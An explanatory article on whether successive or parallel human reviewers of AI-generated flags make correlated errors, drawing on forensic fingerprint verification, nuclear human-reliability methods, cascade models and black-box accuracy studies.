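# Do several human reviewers of an AI flag check it independently?

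## How AI flags are reviewed by more than one person

Organisations use AI systems to search material that no staff could review in full, such as card payments, medical scans, messages on a platform and police photo files. The system picks out a small share of the items for people to review, and each of these outputs is called a flag, or in many offices an alert. Acting on a wrong flag may lead to a needless biopsy or the arrest of the wrong person, so organisations often have a second person check the first person's decision. The EU's AI Act will require this for certain biometric matches. Different fields call the practice "peer review", "double reading", "verification" or "four eyes".

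Two successive reviewers who each let through one wrong flag in ten will together let through one in a hundred only if their mistakes are independent. Their mistakes could be related for several ordinary reasons.

### One flag, from score to decision

Suppose a bank's system scores every card payment from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles past fraud, and the bank sets a threshold of 80. A payment that scores 91 passes the threshold and goes into a review queue. The first reviewer sees the payment, the score and perhaps a machine-written reason (new device, unfamiliar country, third large purchase within the hour), then confirms or rejects the flag and leaves a short note. The second reviewer sees all of this, plus the first reviewer's decision and note. If they agree, the bank acts on their decision. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where another person or a group reviews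 it and makes the final decision.

A reviewer can make a false positive by confirming a wrong flag, which here leaves an honest customer with a blocked card, or a false negative by rejecting or missing an item that called for action. The system also produces false negatives. A fraudulent payment that scores 79 falls below the threshold and never enters the queue, so adding reviewers doesn't help catch it. The bank could lower the threshold, but then more harmless payments would enter the queue and each item would get less attention.

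Arbitration starts only when the reviewers disagree. If both confirm the same wrong flag, the case file shows two approvals, just as it would for a correct one, and nobody looks again. A second reviewer therefore corrects errors only by disagreeing, so anything other than the item itself that pushes that person towards agreement makes the second review less useful.

The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) describes how an analyst and a peer reviewer check the results of face searches the center runs for law enforcement agencies. The analyst submits a picture of an unknown person, called a probe image, and the software returns the most likely candidates from a database of known faces. The analyst compares them with the probe by eye. If any look likely, the analyst should send the original images and the results of the examination to a peer reviewer. If the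 peer reviewer agrees, the analyst looks into the candidate's background, checks it against the known details of the case and only then passes a lead to the agency that requested the search. The center treats the lead as advisory, and it does not establish probable cause on its own.

The peer reviewer in Indiana knows the analyst's answer before looking at the faces. The reviewer may catch a false positive but has no chance to catch a false negative, because when the analyst finds no likely candidate, the center informs the requesting agency and the procedure ends. The procedure also has no step for when the reviewer disagrees with the analyst, though it has one for when they agree. It does help to keep a candidate's criminal record from influencing the judgement about the face, because the background check comes after both comparisons. Such influence from information irrelevant to the item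 judged is called contextual contamination.

### Judging in parallel

In the parallel arrangement, two people receive the same item, and each records a judgement before they share anything. A person or the software then compares the two judgements. The case closes if they match and goes to arbitration if they differ, as in the chain. Some breast-screening programmes have their two readers (the term for reviewers in medical imaging) work this way.

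What the second reviewer knows matters more than the order in which people review. A laboratory can run its reviews one after the other and still hide the first result. In what forensic scientists call blind verification, the second examiner does not know the first examiner's conclusion and cannot see the notes. In open verification, the second examiner knows the conclusion and may see the notes.

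OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019) describes both blind and open verification. (OSAC, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science, drafts standards for American laboratories; friction ridges are the ridges on fingers, palms and soles.) A blind verifier should receive only unmarked, unenhanced images of the prints. An open verifier also receives the first examiner's documentation and conclusion. OSAC recommends that the open verifier carry out and record a fresh examination before turning to the first examiner's notes, but according to a footnote, some laboratories skip this. "Open verification" can therefore mean either a complete re-examination by someone who knows the first examiner's conclusion or a read through a colleague's notes. The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board published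 the finished version as *Best Practice Recommendations for the Verification Component in Friction Ridge Examination* (2022).

Blinding takes time because the verifier has to repeat the whole examination from raw images. OSAC's *Blind Verifications in Friction Ridge Examinations* (2025), a call for research, describes it as operationally burdensome and asks for studies weighing that burden against any gain in accuracy.

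"Independent" review can mean two things. A draft of the AAFS Standards Board's *Terminology Related to Friction Ridge Examination* (2025) defines an independent examination as an autonomous one, "but not necessarily one without knowledge of a prior examiner's decision". By that definition, a laboratory can truthfully report that a second examiner independently verified a match even if that examiner already knew the first examiner's decision. An organisation that meets this definition can still fall well short of the stricter one statisticians use. They call two reviewers conditionally independent if, given the true answer, an error by one doesn't change the probability that the other errs.

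### Four ways errors become linked

When two reviewers make the same mistake on the same flag, the case file rarely shows why. The error correlation measures how often they make errors on the same items, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always, when their error rates are equal), but it does not separate the causes. Shared errors have four main causes, which need different remedies.

The simplest way reviews lose independence is that the second reviewer copies the first. The reviewer may not be lazy or even aware of doing it. Someone who opens a case already marked "confirmed" knows what to look for, finds it, and reads an ambiguous detail as support. Disagreeing also means a longer note, an arbitration, and possibly an awkward conversation with a colleague. The influence of a known earlier conclusion is called verification bias, or alliterative bias among radiologists, and hiding the first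 decision from the second reviewer removes it.

Hiding the first decision, however, does not stop both reviewers from deferring to the same score of 91, even if they work in separate buildings. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. They distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction from the machine, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In the bank, a reviewer who confirms a bad flag because the score is high makes an error of commission, while one who passes over a suspicious payment because it carries no flag makes an error of omission. A machine-written reason could make the two reviews even less independent, since both reviewers would start from the same account of what is suspicious. The direct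 remedy is to withhold the score and the reason, at least until each reviewer has recorded a first opinion.

Reviewers can also make the same error without influencing each other, because some items mislead most people. The Expert Working Group on Human Factors in Latent Print Analysis, which two US agencies convened, reproduces an example from a 1995 comparison exercise between laboratories. It shows a mark from one of two identical twins next to very similar recorded prints from both. An examiner who picks the wrong twin is misled by how alike the prints are, and the next examiner faces the same likeness. This is called shared difficulty, and blinding does not reduce it. A second reviewer who brings something different, such as a better image or another method, might help, though some photographs are too poor for anyone to judge reliably.

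A first reviewer may also make less effort if they know that a colleague will check the case, and the colleague may make less effort because they assume the first reviewer was careful. Psychologists call this reduced effort on shared tasks social loafing. Both people then tend to miss the same errors, the ones that only a careful look would have caught. Unlike copying, social loafing can happen even when both reviewers are fully blinded, because each still knows that the other exists.

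### Why forensic science is the place to look

Most review chains around AI systems are new, but fingerprint examiners have worked in a very similar system for decades. A computer search returns possible matches, an examiner judges them, and a colleague verifies the identification. Fingerprint work also suits experiments, because researchers can collect prints from known fingers and so know the right answer to every test.

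The FBI turned to computers because its fingerprint files had grown too large for its staff to handle. Moses, Higgins and colleagues, in *Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS)*, recount that by the early 1960s the bureau's criminal file covered about 15 million people, or 150 million single fingerprints, and that it searched roughly 30,000 incoming cards a day. One employee could fully classify and search an average of 3.3 cards an hour. The FBI wanted a machine that would narrow the file to a very short list of probable matches for people to check.

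That output is a candidate list of the database records that most resemble the item searched, usually in order of score. Face searches work the same way. NPL (2025), the British national measurement laboratory, describes a search that returns an adjustable number of reference images that best match the submitted one. SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, divides the work as the FBI did, with software narrowing the field to a small candidate list and a trained person comparing the images.

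Unlike the bank's flag, a search for the top 20 candidates returns 20 people whether or not the right one is in the database, unless the operator also sets a minimum score. If the right person is missing, the examiner gets the 20 closest strangers in a file of millions. These are among the most misleading wrong answers possible, so the search itself adds to shared difficulty. Because of this danger, OSAC recommends blind or multiple verification when an examiner makes a single identification to a particular person after a database search.

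The list can also omit the true match. Moses and colleagues estimate, from the requirements that agencies write into purchase contracts, that a search has about a 70 to 80% chance of finding a crime-scene print's mate in the database, so a search that finds no match doesn't rule anyone out.

### The four steps of ACE-V

Examiners assess a candidate using ACE-V, which stands for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. OSAC (2020) traces the method to R. A. Huber of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, who wrote about it in 1959 and 1972. Huber held that any other competent scientist could be expected to reach the same conclusion, and the verification step grew out of this idea. A US working group adopted ACE-V as the fingerprint standard in 2002, and examiners also use it for footwear marks and photographs.

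The Expert Working Group explains the steps in order.

- **Analysis.** The examiner studies the latent print, the mark someone left by accident, and asks whether it holds enough detail to be worth comparing. The detail runs from the general flow of the ridges (loops, whorls, arches), through the points where single ridges end or fork, to the shapes of ridge edges and the positions of pores. Pressure may have distorted any of it. The examiner then analyses the exemplar, a print that someone took deliberately from a known person.
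- **Comparison.** The examiner puts the two side by side and looks for agreement and disagreement. A whorl against an arch takes a split second to rule out. Closer pairs need a ridge-by-ridge search.
- **Evaluation.** The examiner reaches a conclusion, traditionally identification, exclusion or inconclusive. Examiners do not share a single threshold. Some want a set number of matching features, perhaps eight or twelve, and others use no fixed number.
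- **Verification.** A second examiner checks the conclusion. At one extreme this person assesses the first examiner's work, and at the other re-examines the prints without knowing the result.

In *Examination Process*, Vanderkolk describes the steps as recurring and blending, so that an examiner analysing the second print is already comparing it with the first and beginning to evaluate. Vanderkolk also warns examiners against treating a detail in one print as grounds for finding it in the other. If a candidate's print can influence what an examiner sees in a smudged mark, a colleague's annotated copy of that mark could plausibly influence what a verifier sees.

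OSAC's minimum requirement for verification covers identifications, exclusions and findings of support for a common source, but a footnote exempts the individual candidates returned by a database search. An examiner who wrongly passes over the right person, say at position 14 on the list, may be the only person who ever looks at that pair of prints.

Laboratories have their own way of arbitrating disagreements. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for the Resolution of Conflicts in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019) recommends that the two examiners first talk and try to agree on what the prints best support. If they cannot, a manager chooses among a third examiner who works blind, a panel that reports its majority view, and an outside laboratory that does not receive the earlier results. If the third examiner sides with the second, the second takes over the case. Nobody may force an examiner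 to sign a conclusion that he or she rejects, and if the conflict remains after these steps, the laboratory reports that its examiners reached no consensus. OSAC also recommends that managers track how often examiners conflict and why, because the pattern may reveal gaps in training or policy.

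## The probability that two reviewers make the same mistake

Suppose an AI system raises 1,100 flags, of which 100 are right and 1,000 are wrong. Each reviewer errs on 10% of either kind, so one reviewer working alone confirms 90 of the right flags and 100 of the wrong ones. Before the review, 9% of the flags were right. Among those the reviewer confirms, 47% are. (The equal rates keep the arithmetic simple. Fingerprint examiners, for instance, miss true matches far more often than they declare false ones.)

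Now a second reviewer with the same error rate looks at every flag, and the organisation acts only if both confirm it. The second reviewer could repeat 10 of the first reviewer's 100 wrong confirmations, or all 100, and the fewer they repeat, the more the second review helps.

### The formula

Let E₁ equal 1 when the first reviewer errs on a flag and 0 otherwise, and let E₂ do the same for the second. Both have the average p, which is the error rate, and the variance p(1 − p). The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both reviewers err, so its average is the probability we want. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, here P(both err) − p². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the error correlation:

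ρ = (P(both err) − p²) / p(1 − p)

and therefore

**P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)**

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the excess. Dividing the sum by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the probability that the second reviewer errs on a flag that the first got wrong. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 55%. A second reviewer who is wrong about one flag in ten overall is then wrong about more than half of the flags that the first got wrong, where the organisation needed a correction.

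The same excess applies to correct answers, so both reviewers are right with probability (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p). For the 1,100 flags, on average:

| Who must confirm | Right flags confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two, ρ = 0 | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 85.5 | 55 | 61% |
| Two, ρ = 1 | 90 | 100 | 47% |

With ρ = 1 the organisation pays two people and gets the decisions of one.

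This is easy to miss in office statistics, because a manager who takes agreement as a sign of quality would prefer the pair with ρ = 1. That pair disagrees on none of the 1,100 flags, while the pair with ρ = 0.5 disagrees on 99 and the independent pair on 198.

To find ρ, one has to separate the right flags from the wrong ones and correlate the two reviewers' errors within each group. Correlating their decisions over the whole queue doesn't give ρ either, because the decisions correlate simply from both people being mostly right. In the example, two reviewers with completely independent errors still have decisions that correlate at 0.37. Confidence ratings also need care, because their correlation can differ from that of the decisions. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), which models the tests an AI system must pass before release, distinguishes the correlation of underlying scores from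 that of pass-or-fail results. If half the items pass, a correlation of 0.5 between scores corresponds to only 0.33 between results.

### When one reviewer is better than the other

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the formula for unequal error rates and applies it to pairs of language models judging the same claims. The probability that both reviewers err is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. This probability cannot exceed the lower of the two error rates. With error rates of 10% and 5%, it is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if they overlap as much as possible, a tenfold difference with no change in either reviewer's accuracy.

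A weaker second reviewer can therefore be the better choice if their mistakes are less correlated with the first reviewer's. A pair whose second reviewer errs on 20% of flags, independently of the first, confirms 20 wrong flags, compared with 55 if the second reviewer errs on 10% and the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. However, the pair with the weaker reviewer also confirms fewer right flags, 72 instead of 85.5.

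But a small gain in independence may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, crossing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between pairs mattered more than whether the two models shared a family.

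### Why blinding cannot bring the correlation to zero

Shared difficulty remains under blinding, and its effect can be calculated. Give each flag a difficulty θ, the share of qualified reviewers who would get it wrong. If two blinded reviewers, picked at random, look at the same flag, neither influences the other, and both err with probability θ². Over the whole queue, the joint error rate is the average of θ². By the definition of variance,

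**average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ**

The average of θ is the error rate p. So even with perfect blinding, two reviewers both err on the same flag at a rate of p² plus the variance of θ across flags. Setting this equal to the earlier formula gives ρ = (variance of θ) / (p(1 − p)), which is zero only when every flag is equally hard.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 wrong flags are ordinary and mislead 5% of reviewers, while the other 100 are close look-alikes and mislead 55%. One reviewer still confirms 100 wrong flags, 45 ordinary ones and 55 look-alikes. Two blinded reviewers both confirm 2.25 of the ordinary flags (900 × 0.05²) and 30.25 of the look-alikes (100 × 0.55²). The total is 32.5, more than three times the 10 expected if their errors were independent, and ρ is 0.25 even though neither reviewer copied the other.

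If the same two people worked openly on this queue with ρ = 0.5, they would confirm 55 wrong flags. Blinding them would reduce that only to 32.5.

A second reviewer who finds different flags hard could catch more of the first reviewer's mistakes. The covariance between the two people's difficulties then replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. If a different set of 100 flags misleads the second reviewer, the pair confirms only 7.5 wrong flags, fewer than with independent errors. This is the best argument for pairing people who have different training or tools, or a person with a machine. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* models how failures correlate in one such pair, a person reading X-ray films for cancer and the computer that helps them.

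The variance result comes from software engineering. Some engineers had separate teams write the same program and combined the versions' outputs by vote, hoping that one team's bug would not appear in another's code. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, defined θ as the share of programmers whose version would fail on a given input. They proved that versions drawn at random from such a population fail independently only if θ is the same for every input that can occur. Keeping the teams apart makes the choice of versions independent, but does not guarantee that they fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported tests of such programs and concluded that any analysis of their reliability must include dependent errors. Littlewood, Popov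 and Strigini (2001) reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and treated the assumption of independence as untenable.

The two levels of the argument also appear in data. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models repeatedly made rough numerical estimates. Once each item's average error was subtracted, repeated answers from the same model were practically uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032). But the average errors of two different models on the same items correlated strongly, at 0.60 to 0.69 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items. Faulty answer keys could also produce this pattern, but removing suspect items changed the shared error by only about 5%. Because the study tested models estimating quantities, not people judging flags, the size of the correlation doesn't carry over to human reviewers, but the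 mechanism does.

### Adding a third and a fourth reviewer

If reviewers' errors were independent, each additional reviewer would cut the wrong confirmations by a factor of ten, from 100 with one reviewer to 10 with two and 1 with three. In the queue with look-alikes, where blinded reviewers must all confirm a flag, one reviewer leaves 100 wrong confirmations, two leave 32.5, three leave about 17 and four leave about 9. Four blinded reviewers therefore do about as well as two independent reviewers would. If the right flags vary in difficulty in the same way, all four reviewers confirm only 74 of the 100 right flags, and the organisation misses the other 26.

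The correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how often three make the same mistake. Suppose instead that about 308 of the wrong flags each mislead 32.5% of reviewers and the rest mislead nobody. One reviewer still confirms 100 wrong flags and two still both confirm 32.5, but three all confirm about 11 instead of 17. For a similar reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how software versions fail together.

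When an organisation averages or counts reviewers' opinions, a common summary is the effective number of reviewers, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It gives the number of independent reviewers whose average would be equally steady. If ρ = 0.5, two reviewers are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total to 2, because the formula's limit is 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to a language model that rates the same item ten times, and finds that the ten ratings are equivalent to between one and two independent ones. Using different models helps only a little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were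 wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

All of this assumes that each person's error rate stays the same as the chain grows. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that backup can encourage social loafing, which would raise the error rate.

### The five levels in the THERP handbook

Nuclear engineers needed to estimate the dependence between human errors long before anyone had measured it in their plants. Their standard method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), sorts the dependence between two human actions into five levels. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out these levels in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final edition followed in 1983. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second action fails if the first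 has failed. In these formulas, k is the second action's basic error rate, which is its error rate when nothing else influences it.

| Level | Chance the second fails | With k = 0.1 | Equivalent ρ | Wrong flags both confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1/20 | 14.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 1/7 | 22.9 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 1/2 | 55 |
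| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100 |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the five formulas from the 1983 edition, and these match the rounded values that Swain and Guttmann tabulated in 1980 (0.15, 0.23, 0.55 and 1.0 for a basic rate of 0.1). It also rewrites all five as a + (1 − a)k, where k is the basic rate and the weight a is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The chance of a repeated error derived above, p + ρ(1 − p), rearranges to ρ + (1 − ρ)p. So for two reviewers with equal error rates, the THERP weight is ρ, and the pair with ρ = 0.5 has what the handbook calls high dependence.

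The match no longer holds when the error rates differ. Swain and Guttmann give an example with high dependence in which the error rate is 0.01 for the first task and 0.001 for the second. The joint error rate is 0.005, five times the second task's own rate, which is impossible if 0.001 is how often the second task fails overall. A joint rate of 0.005 is possible only if failing the first task makes people worse at the second. Reversing the order of the tasks gives 0.0005, a tenth of the original result. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, also compare THERP with the probability theory of dependence and find that THERP's dependence levels do not cover the range of dependence consistently.

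The weights did not come from measurements either. Swain and Guttmann wanted values that would "lead to believable answers" for nuclear plants. They first tried spacing the levels at about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way to complete dependence, but dropped that spacing because the jump from zero to low dependence was too big. They advised analysts to use real data wherever they had any. Yang and Park point out that the field has used the weights unchanged for more than four decades.

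They tried to estimate the weight themselves, using student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions by the same operator, the estimates ran from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on one or two joint failures among 12 to 16 trials, so it is hard to conclude more than that dependence varies a lot. In a later model from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the analyst instead asks how the first error changes the situation in which the next action takes place, and recalculates the error probability accordingly.

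The handbook is more useful today for its reasoning about which level of dependence to choose. Swain and Guttmann call full independence "most unusual" when one person checks another's work, and they consider complete dependence unlikely too. They expect dependence to be higher when the two people have similar status, training and responsibility.

They illustrate the levels of dependence with a man who checks his own tax return. If he adds up a column of figures from the top, as he did the first time, dependence is high. Adding from the bottom lowers it, though he can still misread an unclear 3 as an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts over, his arithmetic is close to independent of the first attempt, but he will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. Waiting has roughly the same effect as blinding two reviewers, and the ambiguous instruction is an example of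 shared difficulty.

### When ignoring the evidence is rational

In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that copying others can be the best choice even for careful people who want the right answer. This copying is called an information cascade.

In a simpler hypothetical queue, half the flags are right. Each reviewer examines the item and forms a private reading of whether the flag is right. Each reading is correct 90% of the time, independently of the other readings. The reviewers then decide in turn, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the readings behind them. Each reviewer confirms the flag if those decisions and their own reading make it more likely right than wrong, and follows their own reading if the odds are even.

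1. The first reviewer reads the flag as right. The odds are 9 to 1 in its favour, so the reviewer confirms.
2. The second reviewer also reads it as right and confirms. (A contrary reading would have brought the odds back to even, and the reviewer would have followed it and rejected the flag. The confirmation therefore reveals a favourable reading.)
3. The third reviewer reads the flag as wrong. The two confirmations give odds of 81 to 1 that it is right, and the private reading divides these by 9. That leaves 9 to 1 in favour, so the third reviewer confirms too.

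The third reviewer is acting rationally, because confirming is the better bet for anyone who can see only two confirmations and one contrary reading. But this reviewer would have confirmed regardless of their private reading, so the third signature adds no information. Every later reviewer is in the same position, so the file may end up with nine signatures that rest on the readings of two people.

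When a flag is wrong, the first two reviewers both misread it 1% of the time. An open chain of nine reviewers confirms about 1.2% of wrong flags, including cases where the first two disagree and the process starts over. If the same nine people judged blind and voted by majority, they would confirm about 0.09%.

The model depends on people seeing decisions without the evidence behind them. A note that says "ear shape matches, but the photo is poor" gives the third reviewer more information than a ticked box, and might stop a cascade. But the note can also add to verification bias, which is absent from the model because earlier decisions are assumed not to sway anyone's private reading. Blinding reviewers to earlier decisions and notes avoids both the cascade and the bias.

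### Acting if both confirm or if either does

So far the organisation has acted on the 1,100 flags only when both reviewers confirmed. It could instead act when either one does.

| Rule | ρ | Right flags acted on | Wrong flags acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both confirm | 0 | 81 | 10 |
| Either confirms | 0 | 99 | 190 |
| Both confirm | 0.5 | 85.5 | 55 |
| Either confirms | 0.5 | 94.5 | 145 |
| Either rule | 1 | 90 | 100 |

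Requiring both reviewers to confirm a flag reduces false positives, because the organisation acts on a wrong flag only if both make the same mistake. It also increases false negatives, because one mistaken rejection is enough to drop a correct flag. If the reviewers are independent, a single reviewer's 100 false positives fall to 10, while the 10 false negatives rise to 19. Acting if either reviewer confirms has the opposite effect, reducing false negatives to 1 and increasing false positives to 190.

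Correlation weakens both effects. Under the "both" rule, moving from ρ = 0 to ρ = 0.5 raises false positives from 10 to 55 but lowers false negatives from 19 to 14.5. Swain and Guttmann describe the same pattern in plants. Dependence makes a failure more likely if it takes two errors to cause it, and less likely if one error is enough. In their example, either of two neighbouring valves can keep a system working. If an operator forgets each valve once in 100 times, an analyst who assumes independence expects the system to fail once in 10,000 times. If forgetting one valve always means forgetting the other, the system actually fails once in 100 times.

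Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, switching from "both" to "either" means acting on 18 more right flags and 180 more wrong ones if ρ = 0, or 9 more and 90 more if ρ = 0.5. The ratio is ten to one in both cases, so switching is better only if missing a right flag does more than ten times the harm of acting on a wrong one. That is plausible for a possible cancer when the next step is another scan, but hard to defend when the next step is an arrest.

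Arbitration is a compromise between the two rules, since it sends only the disputed flags to someone else. Of the 198 flags on which the independent pair disagrees, 18 are right, or one in eleven, the same share as in the original queue. When reviewers are as likely to reject a right flag as to confirm a wrong one, one confirmation and one rejection cancel out, and the arbitrator has no more evidence than the AI's original flag provided.

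The arbitrator never sees the errors that both reviewers make, so even a perfect arbitrator would leave 10 wrong flags confirmed and 1 right flag rejected if the reviewers were independent. With ρ = 0.5, the figures would be 55 and 5.5, and the arbitrator would see half as many cases. For this reason, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI systems that grade medical notes, recommends that clinicians also review a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.

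## What tests of forensic examiners working alone show

Researchers can measure shared difficulty by giving the same items to many people who never communicate, then checking their answers against the truth. Forensic scientists call this a black-box study, which the National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* defines as one that measures the accuracy of examiners' answers without information on how they reached them. Each examiner judges a series of fingerprint pairs, some from the same finger (matching) and some from different fingers. Because many examiners judge each pair, any two of their answers show what would have happened if one examiner had blindly verified the other's.

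The examiners see no machine score and no colleague's notes, and they know nobody will check their answers before those answers count. They therefore can't copy each other or defer to a score, and they have little reason for social loafing. If two examiners make the same mistake, the likely cause is the prints themselves or something in their shared training.

### The first large fingerprint test

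In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 practising examiners about 100 fingerprint pairs each from a pool of 744. The pool had 520 matching pairs and 224 non-matching pairs, and an average of 23 examiners saw each pair. The researchers picked difficult look-alikes for the non-matching pairs by searching an FBI database of 58 million people, so the examiners faced the kind of wrong candidate that a machine search produces.

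The examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a rate of 0.1%. Five examiners made the six errors, and no two of them erred on the same pair, so a blind verifier would have contradicted all six. On one of these pairs, 24 of 30 examiners correctly excluded the print, five called the comparison inconclusive and one made a false identification.

Six errors are a small sample. The other examiners who compared those six pairs gave 143 answers, and if errors were independent, only 0.2 repeats would be expected. But if examiners repeated each other's false positives 2% of the time, there would still be no repeats in 143 answers about one time in eighteen. Either way, a blind verifier would catch nearly all errors of this sort. Some prints may also have been harder for examiners in general. Four of the five latent prints involved in the errors came from galvanised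 metal, compared with only 18% of all non-matching latents. On that surface, the treatment that makes prints visible often turned the ridges light instead of dark.

Ulery and colleagues add that the verifier needs a mix of cases with different conclusions. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the verifier can guess the first examiner's conclusion without seeing it.

False negatives were far more common than false positives. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching pairs they compared, and 85% of examiners did so at least once, although 65% said they were unaware of having made such an error since training. The errors occurred on half of the pairs, but some pairs had more than others. On the worst pair, which had a badly distorted exemplar, 15 of 18 examiners made a wrong exclusion and none made an identification, so a second opinion or a majority vote would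 usually have repeated the error.

One examiner wrongly excludes 5.3% of all matching pairs (this is lower than 7.5% because the total includes prints that examiners set aside as unusable). If errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair in 0.3% of cases. The researchers' estimate from the data is 0.85%, which gives an error correlation ρ of about 0.11. A second examiner would repeat about 16% of the first one's wrong exclusions, three times as many as chance alone would produce, and catch the rest.

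### A colleague against a second look by the same person

About seven months later, 72 of the examiners each judged 25 of their pairs again without being told that they had seen them before. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that none of the four false positives in the retests recurred. Of 226 wrong exclusions, the same examiner repeated 68, or 30%. From the original answers, the researchers estimate that a different examiner would have made the same error on only 19%.

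A colleague catches more wrong exclusions than the original examiner does seven months later. This is partly because a few error-prone examiners make a disproportionate share of them, and a colleague picked at random is likely to be better than they are. Blind verification of every exclusion would cut wrong exclusions in this group from 8.8% of matching comparisons to an estimated 1.7%.

How many errors a laboratory would catch depends on what it counts as a disagreement. When examiners changed a wrong exclusion on the retest, they mostly moved to a more cautious answer. They called 97 of the 226 pairs inconclusive and 14 latents unusable, and correctly identified only 47. The 81% for a second examiner also includes such cautious answers. In the retest, a laboratory would have caught 70% of the errors if it started arbitration whenever an exclusion met any other answer, including an inconclusive,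 but only 21% if it did so just when an exclusion met an identification.

If a laboratory short of staff verified only the comparisons that the first examiner found hard, it could miss wrong exclusions. In the original test, examiners rated 13 of their wrong exclusions "Very Easy/Obvious", and difficulty ratings did not predict whether an examiner would repeat a wrong exclusion. The ratings do predict disagreement in general. Other examiners reproduced 85% of the identifications that the first examiner rated medium or easier, but only 55% of the harder ones.

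### Errors that gather on people and errors that gather on pairs

By 2021 the FBI's search software had improved and its database had grown to 128 million people. The draft instructions for a new test, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, include the concern that the highest-ranked wrong candidates might now look much more like the true source, which would make examiners' work harder.

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 156 examiners, each assigned 80 non-matching and 20 matching pairs. The false positive rate was 0.2%, with no evidence of an increase since the first test. One participant made most of the false identifications, and again no other examiner repeated any of them. Examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching pairs, and other examiners reproduced 15%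 of those errors, so false negatives were somewhat concentrated on particular pairs.

This difference matters for review because a second reviewer is effective against errors concentrated in particular examiners. A colleague who checks an error-prone examiner's work usually has a lower error rate and no particular reason to err on the same items. For two reviewers picked at random, the variance formula includes only differences in difficulty between items.

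Footwear examiners show a similar pattern. In *Accuracy, Reproducibility, and Repeatability of Forensic Footwear Examiner Decisions*, one participant again made most of the false identifications. Other examiners reproduced 1.1% of the false identifications and 19.9% of the wrong exclusions. The correlations in this table follow from the published rates and the formula for ρ.

| Test | Reported by | Matching pairs wrongly excluded | Chance that another examiner repeats the error | ρ |
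|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, first test | Ulery and colleagues | 5.3% | 16% | 0.11 |
| Same test, the 72 retested examiners | Ulery and colleagues | 6.3% | 19% | 0.14 |
| Fingerprints from newer searches | Hicklin and colleagues | 4.2% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Footwear | *Forensic Footwear Examiner Decisions* | 6.0% | 20% | 0.15 |

The values of ρ are low, between the levels the nuclear handbook calls low and moderate dependence, or just above that range. But the tests removed almost every cause of shared error except the difficulty of the material. ρ would probably be higher for the same material in an office where reviewers also see each other's decisions and the machine's score.

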